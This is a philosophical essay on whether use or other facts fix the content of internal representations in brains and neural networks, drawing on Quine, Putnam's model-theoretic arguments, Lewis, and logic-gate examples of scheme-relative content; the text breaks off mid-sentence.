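# Whether use fixes the content of internal representations, and whether content is determinate in neural networks

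## What content is and what it would mean for it to be indeterminate

Philosophers and cognitive scientists explain much of what people, animals and machines do by supposing that some of their internal states represent things. For example, a pattern of firing in a rat's brain represents the rat's location in a maze, and a pattern of numbers inside an image classifier represents a cat. What a state represents is its content, and a theory of content is meant to explain why the state has that content rather than another, or none. One popular answer is that a state has its content because of how the system goes on to use it. Critics reply that use, and perhaps every other fact about the system, is equally compatible with several contents. This long-running dispute about human language and thought now extends to artificial neural networks, whose internal values researchers can inspect directly.

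The simplest case is a byte in computer memory, such as 01000001. Read as a binary number, it is 65. To a text editor that follows ASCII, the standard code for English characters, it is the letter A. *Binary and Data Representation*, a chapter of the online computing textbook Dive into Systems, gives a toy image code in which 00 is white, 01 orange, 10 blue and 11 black. Under that code, the byte is a row of four dots colored orange, white, white and orange. The chapter comments that "bits have no inherent meaning". Longer strings allow more readings. *The Digitization of Everything*, a Florida Tech teaching page, lists readings of a single 32-bit word that include a negative integer, a positive integer, a processor instruction, a transparent blue and a few characters of text.

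The byte's content is clear because a programmer chose the rule for reading it. A brain has no programmer. Engineers choose a trained network's size and training data, but usually nobody chooses what the individual numbers inside it will stand for. If those numbers have contents, something other than a programmer's choice of rule must determine them.

### Vehicles, contents and interpretation schemes

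The byte is a *vehicle*, the item that does the representing, and on one reading its *content* is the number 65. Vehicles and contents have different properties. A voltage in a memory chip can open a switch, for example, which the number 65 cannot do. The same content can have many vehicles (01000001, LXV, the word "sixty-five"), and a vehicle can have more than one content, as the byte does. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies the distinction to language models, where the vehicle is also what interacts with the rest of the system. Information passes through the system by means of these interactions.

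An *interpretation scheme* is a function *I* that assigns to every state *s* in a set *S* exactly one content *I*(*s*) from a set *C*. For bytes, *S* has 256 members. The place-value scheme gives *I*(01000001) = 65, and ASCII gives *I*(01000001) = A. Even if the only possible contents are the whole numbers from 0 to 255, and each byte must get a different one, there are 256! schemes, a number with 507 digits. So the existence of a scheme on which some state means "cat" is no evidence that the state does mean "cat"; something must favour that scheme over the others.

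Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *semantics*, which states what representations mean, from *metasemantics*, which explains why they mean it. The claim that "+" means addition, or that a certain neuron represents edges, belongs to semantics. The claim that "+" means addition because of how a community uses it, or that the neuron represents edges because of its causal connections with edges, belongs to metasemantics. One can be certain what something represents without having any idea why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) divides the metasemantic question into what makes a state a representation at all and what gives it its particular content. The second question has received most of the attention, and it is where indeterminacy may arise.

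### Indeterminacy and its neighbours

Suppose an archivist finds the byte 01000001 on an old disk, and no copy of the program that wrote it survives. The archivist may never learn whether the byte was a number or a letter, even though the program treated it as one or the other. This is *underdetermination*, where the available evidence doesn't settle the content, though there may well be a fact about what it is. *Indeterminacy* is the stronger claim that there is no fact about which of several contents a representation has, so even knowing everything would not settle it.

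The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the classic example. A translator meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", and later tests support this, since the speaker assents to "gavagai?" when a rabbit is there and dissents when there is only an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so a second translator who writes "undetached rabbit part" passes the same tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine meant there is no right answer, not just that it is hard to find.

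If no test can tell two interpretations apart, we can conclude that there is no fact about which is right only by assuming that the tests cover everything that could make one of them right. Quine made this assumption about translation, because he took the relevant facts to be facts about the speaker's observable behaviour, actual and potential. A philosopher who thinks that the wiring of the brain or the history of the species also helps to fix meaning can accept the whole rabbit story and call it underdetermination. Quine did not extend his conclusion to every claim about a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that most ascriptions of belief correspond to real states of the believer's nerves. He kept "no fact of the matter" for cases where nothing in those nerves, and so nothing the person would do under any circumstances, decides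 the question. The assumption that the tests cover everything is unusually easy to examine in neural networks, because researchers can in principle read every number in them. If two contents remain open after that, only facts outside the network, such as its training and surroundings, could settle which is right.

Ambiguity and vagueness also differ from indeterminacy. "Bat" is ambiguous because English gives it two meanings, and it is a fact that it has both. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) warns against mistaking generality for ambiguity. "Aunt" has one meaning, though it leaves open whether the woman is a mother's sister or a father's sister. Similarly, a network state that responds to both cats and dogs might have the single meaning "pet".

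Writers on neural networks do not always use these terms. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) defines the ambiguity of a representation *R* as the conditional entropy *H*(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* that remains once *R* is known. A byte with three equally likely interpretations has an ambiguity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a byte with one certain interpretation has an ambiguity of zero. This is a sensible measure of how much a decoder can recover, but it cannot distinguish indeterminacy from underdetermination, because a decoder may be uncertain either when there is no fact about the interpretation or when there is a fact that the decoder cannot discover.

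### Why error has to be possible

Whatever fixes content must allow a representation to be wrong. On a crude causal theory, a state represents whatever always causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan has a belief that cats usually cause, and one day a small fox causes it. Joan has surely made a mistake, but on the crude theory foxes now count among the state's causes, so its content becomes "cat or small fox" and the belief is true. Every apparent error would widen the content in this way and so would not count as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

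Measuring correlations more carefully does not settle what a state represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches left for an object on the right, and the natural explanation is that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet the states of the visual system correlate with the scene exactly as well as anyone else's. Correlational information is always true, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out, while a representation can be false.

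Misrepresentation can also help explain a model's behavior. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of BERT can misrepresent a noun as a verb. Harding therefore lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion of representation, alongside information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it from its criteria on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Chalmers's approach is probably the best, which is to treat the possibility of error as something an adequate theory must allow for. Meeting this requirement is not enough to show what a state represents.

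If content is indeterminate, it can therefore also be indeterminate whether someone has made an error. If no fact decides whether the content is "cat" or "cat or small fox", then no fact decides whether Joan was wrong about the fox. A rhinoceros would be a mistake on either reading, so the indeterminacy affects only cases where the rival contents disagree.

### Information and use

Most theories of content draw on two kinds of fact, which Chalmers distinguishes by whether they lie upstream of the state, among its causes, or downstream, among its effects. The upstream kind is *information*. A state carries information about X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, which might be present surroundings, the evolutionary past or a network's training. If a unit in a network typically fires in response to cats, that suggests it represents cats. The downstream kind is *use*. Roughly,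 a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. If increasing the unit's activation makes the system talk about cats or seek them out, that is also some evidence that the unit represents cats.

If a representation's content were everything it carries information about, it would have too many contents. Baker and colleagues cite cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's response correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a scrap of texture, and the correlations give us no reason to pick one of these as what the cell represents. Information can also be present in a form that later stages can't readily use. The retina's output, for example, contains what is needed to identify an object, but it must first go through a good deal more processing.

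Considering the system's task rules out some candidate contents and makes error possible again. People often see faces in electric outlets. Suppose a brain area responds to outlets just as it does to faces. If correlation alone fixed its content, it would represent "face or outlet" and never be wrong. But if the task is to pick out other people, responding to an outlet is a mistake. Appealing to a task already goes beyond what the state in fact causes, and theories differ over where tasks come from.

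Chalmers has reservations about both principles. The information principle seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle handles abstract concepts better but often leaves "many indeterminacies", so theorists increasingly combine the two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), for example, ties content both to what produces a state and to what the system is set up to do with it.

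### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers. It consists of *units*, or neurons, arranged in *layers*, and each unit takes on one number, its *activation*, for a given input. A unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. The networks that Lässig trained to sort handwritten digits have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then two layers of 50 units and 10 outputs, for a total of 42,200 weights. Both weights and activations are candidate vehicles. Chalmers suggests that a standing belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights, and a judgement the system is making now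 would be in the activations.

The activations of a layer together form its *activation vector*, a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Suppose a layer has two units, and earlier layers supply it with a number *c*, which is 1 if a photograph shows a cat and 0 if not, and a number *d*, which is defined the same way for dogs. The two units compute *h*₁ = *c* + *d* and *h*₂ = *c* − *d*, and an output unit computes *y* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2. The network labels the photograph "cat" when *y* is 1.

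| Photograph | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog only | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit tracks cats by itself. The first has the same activation for a lone cat and a lone dog, and the second is 0 when both animals are present and when neither is. But adding a cat to the photograph always moves the point by (1, 1), and adding a dog always moves it by (1, −1). These are *directions* in activation space, and by a *feature* inside a network researchers usually mean a direction.

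An *intervention* means setting an internal state to a chosen value and observing what changes. When this network's input is a dog, the vector is (1, −1). Overwriting it with (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, so the dog is labeled "cat". Shifting the vector along the dog direction instead leaves the output unchanged, because the changes in *h*₁ and *h*₂ cancel, so nothing downstream uses the layer's complete information about dogs.

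Researchers do the same to real networks. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its activity. When researchers change the activity pattern for a black tile on square e4 into the pattern for a white one, the network makes moves that suit a white tile.

### Which items represent, and what they represent

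Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds both senses in one influential paper on circuits. Using one word for both confuses a representation's vehicle, the thing inside the network, with its content, the property it represents. Separating the two leaves two questions about any network.

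One question is which items are the vehicles. In the toy network they might be the cat direction and the dog direction. They could equally be the two units, since *h*₁ is the number of the two animals present and *h*₂ is cats minus dogs. If the vehicles are the directions, the output unit reads off the cat direction. If they are the units, it adds the total to the difference and halves the result. The arithmetic is the same either way. Vehicles can also be more abstract than directions or units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) identifies the vehicle for "the two shapes are the same" by the operations that put the system into that state.

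The other question is what the vehicles represent. If the vehicle is the direction (1, 1), and a photograph of a small fox also moves the point that way, the direction may represent cats, with the fox as an error, or it may represent both cats and small foxes, or pointed ears. Knowing exactly which direction is the vehicle does not settle which of these it represents. A researcher could also have good reason to think that a network represents cats without knowing which of its parts do so. Showing that a network has no single correct division into vehicles therefore does not by itself show that its contents are indeterminate.

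## Whether symbols can be reinterpreted without changing any truth

A lone byte has a great many interpretations partly because it stands alone. Words occur in sentences, and sentences are true or false, which ought to narrow the choice. If Ajax is a cat, an interpretation that makes "Ajax is a cat" false looks like a bad one. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this test rules out far less than it seems to. From any interpretation that makes the right sentences true, we can construct others that make exactly the same sentences true and yet change what the words refer to. (A name *refers* to a thing. A predicate such as "is a cat" refers to all the things it applies to, which together make up its *extension*.)

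### Three objects and two predicates

In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) illustrates the argument with three objects: Ajax and Betty, who are cats, and Chad, who is not. To add a second predicate, let Chad be a dog who chases both cats. The language has the names "Ajax", "Betty" and "Chad" and the predicates "is a cat" and "chases".

Now suppose a shuffle, π, sends Ajax to Betty, Betty to Chad, and Chad to Ajax. The animals stay where they are, and only what the words refer to changes. If a word referred to an object before, it now refers to the object π sends that one to.

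| Expression | Original reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | Betty |
| "Betty" | Betty | Chad |
| "Chad" | Chad | Ajax |
| "is a cat" | Ajax, Betty | Betty, Chad |
| "chases" | (Chad, Ajax), (Chad, Betty) | (Ajax, Betty), (Ajax, Chad) |

The new extension of "is a cat" contains a cat and a dog, and leaves out the other cat. Even so, every sentence keeps its truth value:

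| Sentence | Original interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Betty is a cat | True: Betty is in the extension | True: Chad is in the new extension |
| Chad is a cat | False: Chad is not in it | False: Ajax is not in it |
| Chad chases Ajax | True: (Chad, Ajax) is listed | True: (Ajax, Betty) is listed |
| Ajax chases Chad | False: (Ajax, Chad) is not listed | False: (Betty, Ajax) is not listed |
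| Something chases every cat | True, because of Chad | True, because of Ajax |

This works only if all the words are reinterpreted together. If "Chad" alone came to refer to Ajax, "Chad is a cat" would become true. Three objects can be rearranged in five ways besides their original order, so this small language has five other interpretations that give every sentence the same truth value as the original.

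### The general proof

The same recipe works for any number of objects. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, state it for an interpretation *M* and any function π that pairs the objects of *M* one-to-one with the objects of a new interpretation *N*. In Putnam's version the objects are the same ones, rearranged. Three rules define *N*:

- A name *c* refers in *N* to π(*c*ᴹ), where *c*ᴹ is what it referred to in *M*.
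- A predicate *R* applies in *N* to (π(*a*₁), …, π(*a*ₙ)) exactly when it applied in *M* to (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).
- A function symbol *f*, such as "the mother of", gives *f*ᴺ(π(*a*₁), …, π(*a*ₙ)) = π(*f*ᴹ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)).

The proof that *M* and *N* agree on every sentence is by induction, starting with the simplest formulas and moving to those built from them. The formal version of "something chases every cat" contains variables ("there is an *x* such that for every *y* …"), so the proof has to cover formulas with variables. Let *g* be any assignment of objects to the variables, and let π*g* be the assignment that gives each variable *x* the object π(*g*(*x*)). The claim to prove is that a formula is true in *M* under *g* exactly when it is true in *N* under π*g*.

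If a term (a name, a variable or a compound such as "the mother of *x*") picks out *a* in *M*, it picks out π(*a*) in *N*. This follows from the rules for names and functions and the definition of π*g*.

Atomic formulas have the same truth value in *M* and *N*. Suppose the terms in *R*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) refer to *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in *M*. In *N* they refer to π(*a*₁), …, π(*a*ₙ), and by the rule for predicates, *R* applies to these in *N* exactly when it applies to *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in *M*. "*t*₁ = *t*₂" also keeps its truth value, because π never maps two objects to one.

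The truth values of "not φ" and "φ and ψ" depend only on those of φ and ψ. So if φ and ψ each have the same truth value in both interpretations, "not φ" and "φ and ψ" do too. "Or" and "if" can be defined from "not" and "and", so the same holds for sentences built with them.

For "there is an x such that φ", if some object *a* makes φ true in *M*, then π(*a*) makes it true in *N*. Conversely, if some object makes φ true in *N*, that object is π(*a*) for some *a*, and *a* makes φ true in *M*. "Every" can be defined from "there is" and "not", so it needs no separate case.

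A complete sentence has no variables left for *g* to fill, so it has the same truth value in *M* and *N*. The proof doesn't depend on how many sentences there are or what they are about, so it would hold even for a complete and accurate description of the universe.

### Cats, cherries and other possible situations

So far the shuffle has preserved only sentences' actual truth values. Speakers who understand "A cat is on a mat" also know its *truth conditions*, the circumstances, actual or not, in which it would be true. Requiring the shuffle to preserve these too might seem to restore the link between "cat" and cats.

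Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not fix what their words refer to. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser 1995) gives his example, which reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" by letting the reference of "cat" and "mat" vary with the situation. If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats. In all other situations, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, which makes the sentence false, as it should be, because no cherry is on a quark. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before, but in the actual world, which has both cats on mats and cherries on trees, it is about cherries.

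To extend this to a whole language, Putnam treated each possible situation as a separate interpretation and shuffled each one independently. By the proof above, every sentence keeps its truth value in every situation. Button discusses an objection from the philosopher Vann McGee that a proper name ought to refer to the same thing in every situation where that thing exists. This requirement rules out arbitrary shuffling from one situation to the next, but it still allows swapping things that exist in exactly the same situations, as Ajax and the set whose only member is Ajax do on the usual view of sets.

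The truth conditions of whole sentences therefore do not fix the reference of the words in them. Ordinary language has mild cases of this. As Abbott and Hauser point out, "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" have the same truth conditions, though the corresponding words differ in meaning. We can detect that difference by looking at other sentences containing "taller" and "Kim", but we cannot detect Putnam's reinterpretation this way, because it changes the other sentences to match.

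### The Löwenheim–Skolem argument

A shuffle puts different objects in each position but preserves the pattern of relations among them. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) gave a separate argument in which the pattern can change too. It rests on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which is about *first-order* theories. These generalise about objects but not about arbitrary collections of them. A *model* of a theory is an interpretation that makes it true. A collection is *countable* if it is no bigger than the collection of whole numbers, which has the smallest infinite size. The real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, are uncountable. As Button and Walsh state the theorem, a countable first-order theory that has an infinite model has models of every infinite size.

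Set theory proves that the real numbers are uncountable, meaning that no relation pairs them off with the whole numbers. Yet by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if set theory has a model, it has a countable one. The logician Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. In the countable model, "no relation" covers only the relations in the model, and the relation that pairs the model's real numbers with its whole numbers is outside it. The axioms are therefore true both when "uncountable" means what mathematicians intend and when it means something weaker.

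Putnam argued that even the total use of a language, meaning its accepted theory together with every observation, does not single out one interpretation. He supposed that people could measure countably many physical quantities at every point of space and time with rational coordinates, which is far more than anyone will ever measure. Even then, a stronger form of the theorem gives a countable model in which all these quantities keep their correct values.

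This goes beyond the permutation argument because permuting reference never changes a truth value, whereas a sentence that the theory leaves open can be true in one model and false in another with a different structure. Putnam's example was the axiom "V = L", roughly the claim that every set can be built up by a certain step-by-step procedure. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute it, and the logician Kurt Gödel came to think it false. Putnam proved that, for any countable collection of real numbers, set theory with "V = L" added has a model containing that collection, so the theory can accommodate every measurement. He argued that if only theory and observation fix the intended interpretation, there is no fact about whether "V = L" is true.

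The argument also has a limitation that the permutation argument lacks. *Second-order* theories can generalise about all collections of objects, and for them Richard Dedekind's theorem shows that arithmetic has only one structure, provided that "all collections" really means all. Putnam replied that the use of the symbols doesn't settle this, since they can also be interpreted so that "all" covers only some collections. Button notes that the permutation argument works just as well for second-order theories, even when "all" does mean all. Fixing the structure of arithmetic would therefore still not show that "27" refers to one object rather than another.

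### Causes, and whether they are "just more theory"

Nobody disputes the theorems. To conclude from them that reference is indeterminate, we need the further premise that nothing fixes reference except the truth of the right sentences. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this view *global descriptivism* and explains how one might come to hold it. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other, and the name thereby comes to refer to whoever did those things. This works because the rest of the detective's words already refer. If we try to introduce every word at once in the same way, as referring to whatever makes our whole theory true, there are no old words to rely on. Almost any consistent theory then comes out true of any world with enough objects in it, and it does so in countless ways. (The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell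 in 1928.)

Putnam used this result against *metaphysical realism*, the view that even an ideal theory might be false. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), he imagined a theory with every virtue except, possibly, truth. The theory is consistent, so it has a model of the same size as the world. If we pair the objects in the model with the pieces of the world and reinterpret the predicates to match, the theory is true of the world. The realist will answer that this isn't the intended interpretation, and Putnam challenges the realist to say what makes another one intended.

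Causation is the obvious candidate for ruling out such reinterpretations. Cats often cause people to say "cat", and cherries rarely do. On this view, the interpretation that assigns cherries to "cat" is wrong even though it makes every sentence true. But numbers, if they exist, seem to cause nothing, so causation would not rule out an interpretation that changes only which numbers the number words refer to. It is also hard to say which causes count, since, as Putnam remarked, textbooks may well be the main cause of our beliefs about electrons.

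Putnam's main reply was more general. He called a causal theory of reference "just adding more theory", because saying that causes fix reference adds sentences to our theory, and the argument applies to those sentences too. Suppose we add "Cats cause uses of the word 'cat'". The shuffle also reinterprets "causes", so that it applies to π(*a*) and π(*b*) whenever *a* really caused *b*, and the added sentence remains true.

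Lewis thought that this reply confuses the requirement that an interpretation make the sentences about causation true with the requirement that words actually stand in the right causal relations to the things it assigns to them. The shuffled interpretation meets only the first. If causes fix reference, they do so whatever the word "cause" means. Button and Walsh observe that someone who reinterprets "cause" has then only misinterpreted it.

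Bianchi (2002), in *Naturalizing semantics and Putnam's model-theoretic argument*, accuses Putnam of assuming what he needed to prove. The theorems Putnam relies on are statements about a language, and he assumed that the words he used to state them had definite meanings. That is legitimate, since he was trying to show that the realist's position leads to absurdity. But the realist's claim that "a word refers to whatever stands in causal relation *R* to it" is also a statement about the language, and Putnam gave no reason why it should be open to reinterpretation while his own statements keep their ordinary meaning.

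In a debate, the sceptic can keep asking what gives the words of each answer their meaning. Lewis concedes that the realist can never win such an exchange, but adds that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". He also thinks Putnam's reply is partly right. If we made a theory of reference true merely by deciding to refer in that way, our decision would be one more thing we say or think, and so would be just more theory. Whatever fixes reference therefore cannot depend entirely on our stipulating it. Lewis also points out that Putnam exempted philosophers who believe in a supernatural power to grasp objects. It is hard to see why, since "grasps" is as open to reinterpretation as "causes".

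I think the question-begging charge succeeds against the claim that no constraint could work, but it does not establish that any particular constraint does.

 

Putnam also applied the argument to the mind. Many cognitive scientists suppose that the brain computes in an internal language, "mentalese". Putnam asked how a mentalese symbol could refer to anything outside the brain if the brain's understanding of it consists only in a program for using it, and that program deals only with what is inside the computer. This is a serious difficulty for theories that consider only internal processing, but brains also receive input from outside, as when light from a cat reaches the eyes. Putnam accepted that science might describe how the senses carry information inward, but he denied that such a description could explain determinate reference, again because he took the description to be more theory.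 The shuffle changes which objects are assigned to symbols but leaves the light, the eyes and the nerves as they were, so it cannot show that causes or physical inputs contribute nothing to reference.

### Natural properties as better candidates

Lewis thought that causal theories often work but sometimes fail, and he looked instead for a constraint in the things referred to. Most collections of objects are arbitrary, but a few have members that really resemble one another. Following a suggestion by the philosopher G. H. Merrill, Lewis proposed that the less arbitrary collections are more *eligible* to be what our words refer to. In the example above, the shuffled "is a cat" refers to Betty the cat and Chad the dog, who have less in common than two cats do. The original interpretation is therefore better, whatever anyone says or thinks about it.

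Eligibility comes in degrees. The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions needed to get from these to another property, the less eligible that property is. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, and metal things than green things. The correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with assigning eligible referents. This is why people could talk about cats and sticks long before they had words for the properties of quarks. This balance also makes error possible again, because a theory may be false on every interpretation that is eligible enough.

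Bianchi defends a related view, that the world contains properties as well as collections, and that not every collection corresponds to a property. Button is more doubtful. He asks how anyone could find out how eligible a property is, and why there should be exactly one best interpretation. *The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* gives a case where there isn't one. A language has two names, "a" and "b", and one predicate, "R". On one interpretation "a" is Janet, "b" is John and "R" means "is below". On the other, "a" is John, "b" is Janet and "R" means "is above". Being above is just as natural as being below, so the two interpretations are equally natural. A richer language would probably break the tie. A harder problem, which Lewis admitted in a footnote, is that undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all, so his proposal is much more convincing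 against interpretations that use arbitrary collections than against Quine's alternative translations.

### One's own language and someone else's

Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he blamed the realist picture in which a language could have a complete use and still lack an interpretation. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can", he wrote. On his alternative, understanding a sentence consists in knowing how to verify it, and we can reject the shuffled interpretation simply because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs or cherries. This makes use sufficient for reference, but it also means that truth cannot lie wholly beyond what we could verify, which many realists do not accept.

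Button likewise reads the argument as a reduction to absurdity. It targets a strong form of realism, on which the world is largely independent of us, truth is a correspondence between words and things, and even an ideal theory might be radically false. He thinks anyone who takes this last possibility seriously must also doubt whether words refer at all, and that this doubt is incoherent because stating it requires meaningful words. He concludes that this form of realism fails, but he does not adopt Putnam's alternative.

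Van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), which shares its title with Lewis's paper, rejects the step from "true under some interpretation" to "true", and argues that we need neither natural properties nor a new theory of truth to answer Putnam. Suppose a theory implies that infinitely many things are water, when there are only finitely many water molecules. The theory is true if "water" refers to some other, infinite collection, but in our language "water" refers to water, so the theory is false. Van Fraassen also objects to Putnam's instruction to map a model onto the world. We can specify such a mapping only if we can describe the things in the world, and then we can also say that a mapping from "cat" to cherries is wrong.

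For an English speaker, "'cat' refers to cats" is undeniable, although the word could have come to mean something else. Van Fraassen contrasts this with the case of Piet, a Dutch speaker learning English, who asks in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for *katten*. Piet's question can be answered only by investigation. So van Fraassen's solution works for the language one is speaking, and he acknowledges that it does not help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. A scientist who asks what a pattern of brain activity refers to is in the same position as those anthropologists. The pattern is not a word in the scientist's language, and what it refers to depends on facts about the brain and its surroundings that still have to be found.

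## Content relative to a scheme of interpretation

If many interpretations fit a pattern of brain activity, there may be no single right one. The pattern may represent one thing under one scheme of interpretation and something else under another. The question "What does it represent?" would then be incomplete until we specify a scheme, much as "How far away is it?" is incomplete until we know from where.

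### Standing for something

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) against the idea that a picture represents whatever it resembles. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, lecture notes from Florida International University, summarizes his reasons. A woman resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, but she does not represent it. A painting also looks more like other paintings than like what it depicts. Goodman concluded that one thing can refer to another without resembling it, and that "almost anything may stand for almost anything else". Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, gives an example in which a speaker declares that a salt shaker represents the pitcher in a baseball game and a pepper shaker the batter.

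Goodman's remark is about what *may* stand for what, so it doesn't imply that the salt shaker represented a pitcher before anyone said so. In *Representational Genera* (1991), the philosopher John Haugeland gave an account that can apply even where nobody announces a convention. Animals and machines often have to deal with things they can't sense, such as food behind a hill. If something inside an animal guides its behaviour in place of a signal from the food, that inner item stands in for the food. Haugeland added that the item must belong to a general scheme, under which many possible states stand in systematically for many possible things. A pin on a map represents a ship's position partly because the pin would have represented a different position if placed elsewhere.

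A scheme also limits what kind of content a vehicle can have. Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* describes Haugeland's comparison of the sentence "The Earth is round" with a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. The sentence picks out an object and attributes a property to it. The silhouette represents only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint, and a viewer needs background knowledge to work out that a round planet produced it. The sentence could also be true of a transparent Earth, which would not match the silhouette.

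### One gate, two functions

The clearest cases of content that is relative to a scheme come from logic gates, the small circuits engineers use to build computers. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. We can interpret high as 1 ("true") and low as 0 ("false"), or the reverse.

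| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes AND if high means 1, because the output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns a function *f*(*x*, *y*) into 1 − *f*(1 − *x*, 1 − *y*). AND is the product *xy*, so the swap gives 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is OR because it is 0 when *x* and *y* are both 0 and 1 otherwise.

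The voltages are the same under both schemes. Fresco and colleagues use the term *grounding function* for the list of a device's physical inputs and the physical outputs they produce. A claim about a device's grounding function is an ordinary scientific hypothesis, and the grounding function restricts which schemes are available. For example, no uniform labelling of the voltages makes this gate compute "exactly one input is 1", because that function outputs 1 in two rows of its truth table and 0 in the other two, whereas the gate produces the same output voltage in three of its four rows.

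Some functions stay the same when the meanings of high and low voltage are swapped. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it computes NOT whichever voltage means 1. But we cannot infer from this which voltage means 1, so the gate's function can be determinate while the contents of its states are not. Even the function is determinate only if every wire uses the same code. If high meant 1 on the input wire and 0 on the output wire, the gate would copy its input.

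Functions like NOT, which the swap leaves unchanged, are rare. Only four of the 16 functions with two inputs have this property, and each ignores one of its inputs. For *n* inputs, Fresco and colleagues give the share as 2^(2^(*n*−1)) / 2^(2^*n*), which for five inputs is 1 in 65,536. They infer that larger systems are no less prone to indeterminacy than small ones. The inference is suggestive, but the calculation counts all functions equally, and neither evolution nor an engineer picks functions at random.

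The same thing happens with quantities that vary smoothly. Suppose a box adds its input voltages, so 1 volt and 2 volts give 3 volts. If each voltage stands for its number of volts, the box adds. If a voltage of *v* volts stands for 10^*v*, the inputs are 10 and 100, the output is 1,000, and the box multiplies. A slide rule works on this principle. Fresco and colleagues make the same point about a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. One can describe part of this neuron either as adding or as multiplying using logarithms, and they think scientists would have to study neighbouring structures to justify preferring one description.

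There can also be more than one way to group a device's physical states before we label them. In an example that Fresco and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, a device responds to three ranges of voltage. Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and every other combination gives a middle one. When high means 1, the device computes OR if we count the middle range as high and AND if we count it as low. *On two different kinds of computational indeterminacy* distinguishes grouping the states, which concerns what vehicles the device has, from interpreting them, which concerns the vehicles' contents.

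### Cummins's adding machine

Robert Cummins built a general theory of representation on cases of this sort. He asked what representation must be if the *computational theory of cognition* is true, that is, if minds work by computing with representations. His answer, in the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, begins with a puzzle about adding machines. Addition is a relation among numbers, which are not physical states, but a machine has only physical states, such as button presses and displays.

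Let *g* be the function from sequences of button presses to displays that the machine's construction produces. The machine *satisfies* *g*, because the inputs and outputs of *g* are literally events in the machine. Now suppose there is an interpretation *I* that assigns pairs of numbers to the button sequences and single numbers to the displays, in such a way that

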